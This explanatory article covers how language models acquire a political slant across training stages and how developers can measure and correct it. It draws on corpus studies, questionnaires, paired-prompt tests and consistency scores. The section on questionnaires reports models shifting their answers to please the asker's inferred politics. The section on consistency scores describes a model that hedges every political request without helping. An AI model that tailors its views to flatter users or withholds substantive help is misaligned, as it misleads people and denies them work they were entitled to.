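# Correcting a language model's political slant: changing the training corpus or adjusting the model afterwards

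## How a language model acquires a political slant

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people ask them political questions. Between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks, according to Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by a Princeton University research group. A model has a political slant when its answers consistently favour one side, through the positions they express or unequal treatment of the sides. Its developer can try to correct this by changing the text the model first learns from, training the model further, or giving it standing instructions when it runs.

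Whether it makes more sense to change the training corpus or adjust the model afterwards depends a good deal on how the model acquired its slant, and researchers disagree about that. The question of whether the government should admit fewer migrants is enough to illustrate their dispute.

### Three kinds of slant

A chatbot can show a political slant by taking a side, such as telling the user that the government should (or should not) cut migration. It can also give no verdict but cover the sides unequally, for example with four paragraphs on labour shortages and one line on the cost of housing. Or it can refuse requests to argue for one side more often, for example by writing a speech for open borders but declining to write one for closing them.

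OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five types of bias: personal political expression, asymmetric coverage, political refusals, dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying the user's charged language. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, personal political expression and asymmetric coverage were among the most common faults, and refusals were rare. The subject has no settled vocabulary, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

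The distinction matters because a developer can correct one kind of slant and leave another in place. The Princeton group had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions to their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The answers still differed in partisan slant, apparently because of what they emphasised, since Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Those results are preliminary, but if they hold, a rule against stating opinions would do very little to reduce such a model's slant.

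Unequal treatment is also the hardest of the three to identify. An answer that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly in the tests that Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes, and few people would dispute that score. Subtler cases produce disagreement even among automated graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* discusses pairs of answers that Claude marked as uneven and GPT-5 did not, possibly because Claude gave more weight to comparable substance and presentation.

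### Where the chatbots stood in 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted how often an answer gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the figures.

| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
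| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5, a model behind ChatGPT, gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an antidote to "woke" AI. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it gave even more exclusively left-leaning ones. On trans rights, however, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's own, which The Decoder reads as a sign that somebody intervened on particular topics. That seems plausible, but the answers alone are not enough to establish it.

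How far left these models appear depends on what they are compared with. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts, covering 107 political issues through 77 kinds of writing task. They classified each text as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a policy, then compared its stance with the positions of the Swedish parties. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. An answer to the left of the American centre may well be centrist in Sweden. But that cannot fully explain why the Swedish results differ from the Post's, because the Swedish team singled out GPT for its neutral and balanced texts, and GPT was the most one-sided model in the Post's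 test. The kind of task probably matters too, and perhaps the version of the model.

### From web pages to an assistant

Why do Grok and Arya lean left, at least on the Post's questions, if their owners wanted chatbots that did not? The stages at which a slant could enter are easiest to see in a model whose makers publish everything, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data for every stage of the model's training. Commercial recipes are mostly secret and differ in detail, but they follow broadly the same stages.

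**Pretraining** is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict each next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, in a huge collection of documents called the corpus. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log *p* over the corpus, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true or fair, so the model learns the opinions in its corpus the same way it learns the spelling. If seven in ten of the passages that follow a question like ours argue against cutting migration, the model that minimises the penalty will give such arguments about seven-tenths of its probability.

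A language model's developers choose its training corpus. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered out spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted these into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 grades of quality. To set each topic's share, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture that did best on a set of test tasks. That mixture favoured science and software. The final corpus held nearly 6 trillion tokens, 76 per cent of them from web pages and 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

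These choices are meant to improve general ability, but they could also shift the politics of the corpus. For instance, the quality classifier learned to recognize good text partly from chatbot conversations and explanations written for lay readers. If arguments for tighter borders appear more often in angry comment threads than in explanatory prose, a filter like this will remove a disproportionate share of them, even though no one intended it.

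**Midtraining** continues the same next-word prediction on a smaller, selected set of documents. It is often about a tenth of pretraining, but in Olmo 3 it was 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the total. More than half of this material was synthetic: mathematics problems, code, worked reasoning and question-and-answer pairs written by other models. Olmo 3's engineers tested sources in short trial runs and favoured those that raised the model's scores. Political content can enter through the higher-quality web pages, which made up 22 per cent of the mix, and through quiz questions that a model wrote from Reddit posts.

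The model at this point is called the base model. It continues text and does not yet behave as an assistant, so it might follow our question with an essay, a forum argument or five more survey questions. All later training is called post-training, which Anthropic describes as turning a text predictor into an AI assistant.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to predict the desired answers to example requests. Olmo 3's version for everyday chat used about 2.15 million requests, some 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and a chatbot. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers written by an older OpenAI model with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An example answer about migration may therefore carry over any political slant GPT-4.1 had. The Decoder suspects that xAI similarly trained Grok on the same data as rival models, or even on their outputs.

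**Preference training** works on comparisons. It raises the probability of answers judged better and lowers that of answers judged worse. Many developers first train a reward model, which learns to score answers and whose scores then guide the training. The Olmo team took a more direct route over roughly 260,000 requests. In many of its pairs the "better" answer is simply the one from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the "worse" one comes from a sibling about fifty times smaller. The idea is to teach competence, but the training cannot isolate competence. If the large model tends to set out both sides on migration where the small one blurts out a verdict, Olmo 3 learns to set out both sides. If the large model is also a little friendlier to migrants, Olmo 3 can learn that as well. (A last round of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code, has less obvious bearing on politics.)

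A developer can also use this stage to choose how a model handles political topics. Anthropic does so through what it calls character training. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes the company's account of the method on a blog. Staff write down traits, and Claude generates questions relevant to them and several answers to each question. Claude then ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, and a preference model learns from the rankings. Anthropic says it uses this method to reward Claude for treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

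**The system prompt** is text that the developer places before every conversation and can rewrite at any time without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt includes instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to put an opponent's case convincingly. Neutral terms matter in discussions of immigration, where the word used for a person without papers can signal the speaker's politics. Other information that the program supplies with the question can also tilt the answer. When the Princeton participants switched on ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, the answers moved towards their own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small but detectable shift.

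### The corpus or what comes after

One view is that a model learns its slant from the corpus and that later training only hides it. Companies using different methods have produced models that lean the same way, which *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes to the politically slanted text they all train on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data used to train Olmo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage, and the base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, including against restrictive migration policy. They describe the link between the data and the model's slant only as a correlation. The best evidence that later training hides slant comes from research on prejudice rather than party politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work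 in which additional preference training reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place, and other work in which models showed little hostility when a text named a person's race but considerable hostility when only dialect indicated it. By analogy, a model might answer a direct political question impeccably and still show a slant when a user asks it to summarise a news story about migrants.

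The argument from similarity is weaker than it looks because companies also imitate one another's post-training and, as with Olmo 3, train on answers from one another's models. Either practice could produce a shared lean.

The other camp holds that later training determines what users see and takes far fewer resources. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models from laboratories in the United States, France and China with their chat versions, and traced their bias to post-training. That bias was geopolitical, for or against countries, and may not behave like partisanship. But *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* also cites research in which base models were often fairly neutral on politics and the versions tuned to follow instructions were further left. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly 47 days to produce the larger Olmo 3 base model, mostly for pretraining and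 midtraining, and about 9 days for all of its post-training. Changing the prompt takes even fewer resources. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt moves many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trust.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. The first makes a claim about where slant originates and the second about where a developer can control it, so both could be right. They disagree about what happens when somebody trains the corrected model again or asks it something its developer did not foresee. If the old slant is still in the model, it should reappear in those cases.

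A **durable correction** is a change that still holds after further training and under new wordings, topics and languages. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it presents both sides of our question fairly. The correction is durable if the model stays balanced after another company trains it on customer-service records, when the subject turns to gun control, and when the user writes in Spanish. In OpenAI's tests, models that stayed close to objective on a neutral question about the border showed moderate bias when the wording was emotional, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. *It's the humans, not the data* found that the language of the prompt can amplify a model's bias. A buyer, such as a US agency checking a model against the federal rules on neutral AI, might try only a few dozen questions in plain English and could easily approve a correction that fails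 on all of these counts. A durable correction is also not necessarily a good one, since a developer could make a new slant just as durable as a balanced answer.

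## Choosing what to correct and how to measure it

Before correcting a model's slant, a developer has to decide how the corrected model should answer. It could take the midpoint between the parties, reflect the spread of public opinion, treat both sides equally, or give accurate answers even when they favour one side. People call all four "neutral", but each leads to different answers and needs different tests.

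### Four possible targets

The midpoint between the parties is the easiest target to explain. If a model's answers are as far from the Democratic position as from the Republican one, neither party can complain that the model favours the other. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a version of this target in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. For each training topic, they generate one answer with a left-wing spin and one with a right-wing spin, then give the highest reward to answers halfway between the two. But the midpoint moves whenever either party changes its position, and it differs from country to country. It is also itself a political position, as Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues of moderate views in general. Phan and colleagues warn that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could aim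 instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and then recommend policy.

A developer could also try to match the distribution of public opinion, so that each view appears in proportion to its support. Researchers measure how far a model's answers are from poll results with the Wasserstein distance. For a question with *K* ordered options, this is the sum of |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)| over the first *K* − 1 options, divided by *K* − 1, where *F* and *G* are the running totals of the shares choosing each option in the two sets of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers favour more migration, 30 per cent the present level and 10 per cent less. If the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent among Democrats and 10, 30 and 60 per cent among Republicans, the model is 0.15 from the Democrats and 0.50 from the Republicans. But a user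 who asks once gets one answer, which cannot represent the distribution unless it lists every view. The developer also has to choose which public to match, and the majority may be wrong about the facts.

Equal treatment, or even-handedness, means giving matching requests from opposing sides answers that are equally helpful and framed in the same way. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer to a political question, such as how much migration to allow, which makes this approach very attractive. As Phan and colleagues put it, a person who hates cats isn't biased against them if that person dislikes all animals equally. But someone still has to decide which requests match. Phan and colleagues' test pairs socialism with capitalism, which seems natural, but also systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes.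 Anyone who thinks one member of a pair is much worse than the other will consider equal treatment biased.

A model can also treat both sides equally and still prefer one side's policies. In tests by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave even-handed answers to 90 per cent of paired requests. But when it had to choose between US policy proposals, it scored −8.0 on an axis where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Another language model simulated the politicians' positions, so the scale is rough, but the difference between the two results is too large to ignore.

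The case for accuracy is that people ask factual questions to learn the answer. Stanford's Andrew Hall says that answers users find neutral may be factually wrong, and that correct answers may not seem neutral (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). But many political disputes are about values, which statistics can't settle. There is also evidence that training for truthfulness may introduce a political slant.

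The targets conflict most plainly on a question like "Do immigrants commit more crime than people born here?" In a hypothetical country, good statistics show that immigrants commit less crime, and the left-wing party says so. The right-wing party says they commit more, and 55 per cent of the public agree with it.

| Target | Do immigrants commit more crime? | Should the government admit fewer migrants? |
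|---|---|---|
| Party midpoint | About the same amount | Slightly fewer |
| Public opinion | "More" in 55% of answers | Each view in proportion to the polls |
| Equal treatment | An equally strong case for each side | An equally strong case for each side |
| Accuracy | Less | No verdict, but correct figures |

Accuracy favours the left here, and it would favour the right if the statistics were reversed. It is surely the best target for the factual question, since the other three would mislead people. For the policy question, equal treatment is easier to defend than a midpoint or a poll, because it lets the user decide.

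The leading developers' stated goals already combine accuracy and balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists factual accuracy as a goal on every topic, and multiple perspectives as a goal where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. People can still disagree about which questions are settled. A developer can hide a good deal of political judgment in its list of settled questions, but publishing the list at least lets other people object.

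### Questionnaires

The oldest way to measure slant is to give the model a political quiz written for people. The most popular quiz is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place the respondent on two scales, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

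*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that results from the Political Compass Test were fragile with the models of that time. Of 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models, 10 had forced the model to pick an option. When not forced to choose, three of four GPT models gave no valid answers and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of invalid answers from all ten models, 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides, which is arguably what a developer would want.

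Small changes of wording also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues put each statement to two models in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. Both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but changing the wording could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions. When the models wrote free text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. All these reversals were from agreement to disagreement, and about two-thirds of the changes on economics were to the right.

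*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides more worrying evidence for anyone judging a correction. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, half political and half neutral, and ran 2,693 tests. Fine-tuning shifted the scores significantly, but political text had no consistently greater effect than neutral text. Llama 3 changed 44 per cent of its answers after training on political news and 37 per cent after training on film reviews. A developer could therefore train a model on balanced political essays, see its score move towards the centre and credit the essays, even though film reviews might have moved it just as far.

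A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 most partisan items from a large set of US survey questions. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', measured by Wasserstein distance, on 70 to 77 per cent of the items. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose less, to between 85 and 93 per cent, when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time.

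Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models infer that a questionnaire comes from a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. That seems plausible, although a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, and the models had less room to move left than right. Training could change a questionnaire score by changing the model's inference about who is asking, while barely changing the answers conservative users already get.

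Questionnaires can still serve as a quick first check, but a developer shouldn't use one to certify that a correction worked. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that different quizzes agree on the direction of a model's slant.

### Stance over many wordings, and votes in parliament

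Because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, a tester can ask about each issue in many wordings and classify the stance of every answer, as the Swedish researchers did. If support counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1, the average measures the model's lean on the issue, but it does not show whether the model is consistent. A model that is neutral in all ten wordings averages 0, and so does one that supports the policy five times and opposes it five times. The tester should therefore also report the share of answers that take the model's most common stance, which is 100 per cent for the first model and 50 per cent for the second.

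Half the wordings should state the opposite policy. The models Röttger tested generally tended to disagree when they answered freely, and if all the statements take the same side, that tendency looks like a political slant.

Parliamentary votes provide many more questions, and no researcher selected them. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers removed the preambles, whose persuasive language might sway a model, and told each model to vote for or against. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on economics and on culture, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes. They then applied it to the language models' votes. When they left out one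 party at a time and predicted its position, the predictions accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation.

The language models generally scored as centre-left. The Dutch results were more mixed. The models matched progressive parties on economics but were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties on culture, a difference that a single left-right score would have hidden.

This measure suits a developer aiming for the midpoint between real parties, but it forces the language model to choose, just as a questionnaire does, and its statistical model uses data from only 9 to 15 parties per country. Parties also sometimes vote tactically, and accounts of the votes may have been in the language model's training data. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were small and old by 2026 standards.

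### Ratings by users

Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer let the public decide what counts as slanted. They asked 24 models 30 political questions and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations by comparing answers head to head. Harrison writes that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

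One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. A questionnaire would miss this sort of omission. Because Democrats noticed the slant, the ratings are harder to dismiss as partisan grievance.

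But the ratings measure perception, and readers may rate an answer more highly for sounding balanced. The answers that people found more neutral tended to contain words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", which a model can easily add to an empty answer. Hall also concedes that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo and that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. A developer could more realistically use a small panel to check whether automated judges' ratings match people's.

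### Paired prompts and single answers

Anthropic's paired prompts test equal treatment directly. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. According to Anthropic's technical note *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grading model compares the two answers and rates the first as better, the second as better, or both as similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Separate scores record refusals and how often the model raises opposing arguments.

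In November 2025 Anthropic reported pass rates of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against GPT-5's and found that the two agreed on 92 per cent of pairs. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two graders who each passed a random 90 per cent of pairs would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, human graders agreed with one another on only 85 per cent of pairs in a similar exercise.

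The percentage also doesn't show which side the model favours. If a tenth of the pairs are uneven, the model scores 90 per cent whether conservatives got the worse answer in all of those pairs or only half. The grader records which answer was better, so a tester can and should publish how often each side got the worse one.

OpenAI scores answers one at a time. Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks each answer for the five types of bias and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero, so a developer should compare a model's score with theirs rather than with zero.

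This method catches faults that paired prompts can miss. A model that inflames liberals and conservatives equally could pass a test of equal treatment, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying the user's language. Its drawback is that many unequal answers look reasonable in isolation. For example, a caveat about the costs of border enforcement is sensible, and the slant is visible only by comparison with a matching answer about open borders that has no caveat.

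OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is very weak evidence of how the model handles a question on migration.

### Two consistency scores

Phan and colleagues measure equal treatment with two separate scores. They take 50 pairs of subjects, such as immigration reform and border security, and ask for arguments or evidence that each is good, bad, right or wrong. Phrasing each request five ways gives 1,000 pairs of prompts.

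**Sentiment Consistency** measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both subjects. A judge model reads the two answers together, checks them against a list of 38 manipulation techniques, and marks the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. The score is the average over all pairs, as a percentage. **Helpfulness Consistency** measures whether the model gives direct and substantial help. The judge reads each answer separately and marks it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is again the average.

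Suppose the three marks are worth 0, 50 and 100 per cent, and a user asks three hypothetical models to argue that immigration reform is good and then that border security is good.

| Invented model | Answer on immigration reform | Answer on border security | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything | Notes that the issue is complex and people disagree | Notes that the issue is complex and people disagree | 100% | 0% |
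| Agrees with every prompt | Praises "undocumented neighbours" and calls opponents cruel | Warns of "illegals" and calls opponents naive | 0% | 100% |
| Argues each case fairly | Gives three arguments with evidence, in neutral terms | Gives three arguments with evidence, in neutral terms | 100% | 100% |

The hedging model's answers are perfectly symmetrical but useless. The agreeable model does what each user wants, but its vocabulary and the people it blames change with the prompt. A developer who looked at only one of the scores would approve one of these models.

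Real models show the hedging problem clearly. Among 23 commercial releases that Phan and colleagues compared, the old Claude 3 Opus had the highest Sentiment Consistency, at 48.6 per cent, and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency, at 24.4 per cent. The evidence for the opposite failure, arguing whatever users request, is less clear. When the prompt asked it to argue a position, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5 per cent for helpfulness and 71 per cent for sentiment. A model with this failure may therefore do fairly well on both scores if its tone is equally heated each time.

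Helpfulness Consistency also has a misleading name, because it measures the average level of help and doesn't compare the sides. A model that helps the left fully and the right only partially scores 75 per cent. So does a model that helps both sides fully half the time and partially the other half. To distinguish these models, the tester has to report a separate average for each side.

### A protocol to fix before the correction

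The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) averaged four measures: similarity to the language of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, the slant of policy recommendations, sentiment towards public figures, and political quizzes. Of the 20 chatbots tested, two versions of Google's Gemini were the most biased and xAI's Grok was the second least biased. In the survey by Westwood, Hall and Grimmer, users rated Google's models the least slanted and xAI's the second most slanted. The two studies may have tested different versions of the models, but a developer who is free to choose a test after training can probably find one that the model passes. The developer, or a buyer, should therefore write down the following before training begins.

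1. **The target and the pass mark.** The plan should list which questions count as factual and which as disputes over values, and give the score that would count as success on each.

2. **Held-out topics.** The tester should keep whole topics out of the training data, since new wordings of old topics only show that the model has learned those topics. If the developer trains on migration and abortion, the test could use gun control and school vouchers. Each topic needs several tasks and about ten wordings, half of them reversed, from askers who present themselves as conservative, progressive or neither. The number of pairs matters as well: if a model's true score is 90 per cent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 independent pairs and under 1 point with 1,350. Pairs on the same topic are not fully independent, so the real error is larger.

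3. **Several judges.** These should come from different companies, and none should have supplied rewards during training. With GPT-5.5 as the judge of Sentiment Consistency, GPT-5.5 ranked third of six leading models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge it ranked last. Judges can share a bias too. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. People from both parties should check a sample of the verdicts.

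4. **A refusal count for each side.** Two refusals are perfectly equal, and a grader may pass them. Empty answers belong in a separate count, because Anthropic found that GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex.

5. **Factual accuracy.** The test needs questions with well-established answers, about as many awkward for the left as for the right, and a count of the errors in each direction. None of OpenAI's five types of bias covers accuracy. Anthropic's grader considers it for some tasks, but two equally inaccurate answers can still count as even-handed.

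6. **The same tests at every stage.** The tester should run them on the base model, on the model just before and after the correction, and on every later checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training. A base model often answers questions incoherently, so it should also continue the openings of essays and news stories. In Rozado's study the quizzes placed base models near the centre while the other three measures found a mild lean to the left, possibly because incoherent answers average out. The plan should also include a control, a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on neutral text. If the control's scores move as far as the corrected model's, the political content of the correction probably did not cause the change.

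## Finding which training stage the slant comes from

Running the same tests after every training stage shows when a slant becomes visible, but not necessarily what caused it. Fine-tuning may only bring out a preference that the base model already had but showed too inconsistently to measure. A developer who misidentifies the source could spend months rebuilding the corpus when the slant came from a few thousand example answers, or rewrite those answers when it came from the corpus.

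### Political text in the training data

The obvious first step is to examine the data. Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from the pretraining corpora of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the corpora do not overlap. They also examined Olmo 3's midtraining and post-training data. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had about 474,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of the other five collections.

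Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted for that side. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label stood. On news articles that human experts had rated, this method correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may well be larger than the measured one.

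| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
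| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text made up 5.4 per cent of the first four collections on average, and 2.46 per cent of the two post-training sets, where it was much more lopsided. Some of that imbalance may come from safety examples. The most common topics in the political part of the fine-tuning data included clusters of words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful", and a classifier might well label a polite refusal to mock an ethnic group as left-leaning.

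Because the number of documents on each side does not show which policies they support, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, classify the documents' stances on eight policies, including welfare, environmental protection, law and order, and restrictions on migration. A corpus's score on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* documents support the policy and *O* oppose it. To get comparable scores for the language models, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, and paired each version with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

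The two sets of scores matched closely. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the two scores rise and fall together perfectly. Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus. Its stances leaned the same way as the finished assistant's, although on two of the eight policies they were too weak to distinguish from zero. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, and it slightly favoured restricting migration.

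### Why the correlation does not identify the source

Ceron and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model already matches its data after pretraining. But the corpora also match one another, which complicates this interpretation. The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, even though different teams filtered them differently.

When two corpora are this similar, a model that correlates strongly with one must also correlate with the other. If a model's correlation with corpus A is *r*, and corpus A's correlation with corpus B is *q*, the model's correlation with B is at least *rq* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *q*²)). Olmo 3's base model correlates with Dolma 3 at *r* = 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at *q* = 0.956. The model must then correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or more, even though it never trained on RefinedWeb.

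The same problem affects any comparison between stages. Ceron and colleagues also publish document counts for the data from Olmo 2, the previous version, which imply a correlation of about 0.93 between its web corpus and its fine-tuning examples. An imaginary model that completely supported the four policies coded as left-wing and completely opposed the four coded as right-wing would also correlate at 0.93 with that web corpus, although the corpus is far more moderate. Almost any left-leaning model will correlate strongly with almost any left-leaning corpus, whatever made the model lean left.

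Correlation also doesn't measure how strong stances are, so if fine-tuning doubled the strength of all of a model's stances, its correlation with the pretraining corpus would not change. The correlation was 0.91 for Olmo 3's base model and its midtraining data and rose to 0.96 after fine-tuning, but this small rise cannot show that fine-tuning had little effect. Stances were significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight policies, including opposition to restricting migration.

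Ceron and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the correlations as "associative rather than causal" and do not claim that changing the data would shift the model proportionally. Olmo 3 leaned left before post-training began, which is better evidence that the slant comes from pretraining. This is not decisive, because its midtraining data included question-and-answer pairs written by other models, so a base model may already have learned some politics from other companies' assistants.

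### Comparing base models with their assistants

Earlier comparisons of base models with their assistants had different results. Shibani Santurkar and others found in 2023 that base models were further right and moved left after fine-tuning, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The source of the slant became a more pressing question in 2024, when Yujin Potter and others showed that language models can influence users' political beliefs, as Ceron and colleagues recount. Later research found base models close to neutral. Olmo 3's base model is on the left, so there are now three incompatible descriptions of where base models start.

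One reason may be that a base model doesn't have a single position. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model took different sides on different openings. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". On the same openings, the post-trained version gave neutral descriptions or set out arguments for and against.

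Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates Republican from Democratic language. The 84 openings covered a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and only 0.40 in the post-trained one. Tam notes that the scores may not mean quite the same thing in the base model, because she derived the direction from the post-trained model.

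A base model whose answers take the conservative side on healthcare and the progressive side on abortion could average out near zero on a questionnaire. A researcher who relied on that average would call the model neutral and say that post-training had created any consistent lean in the assistant. Someone who read the same model's answers one by one would say that post-training had removed partisanship.

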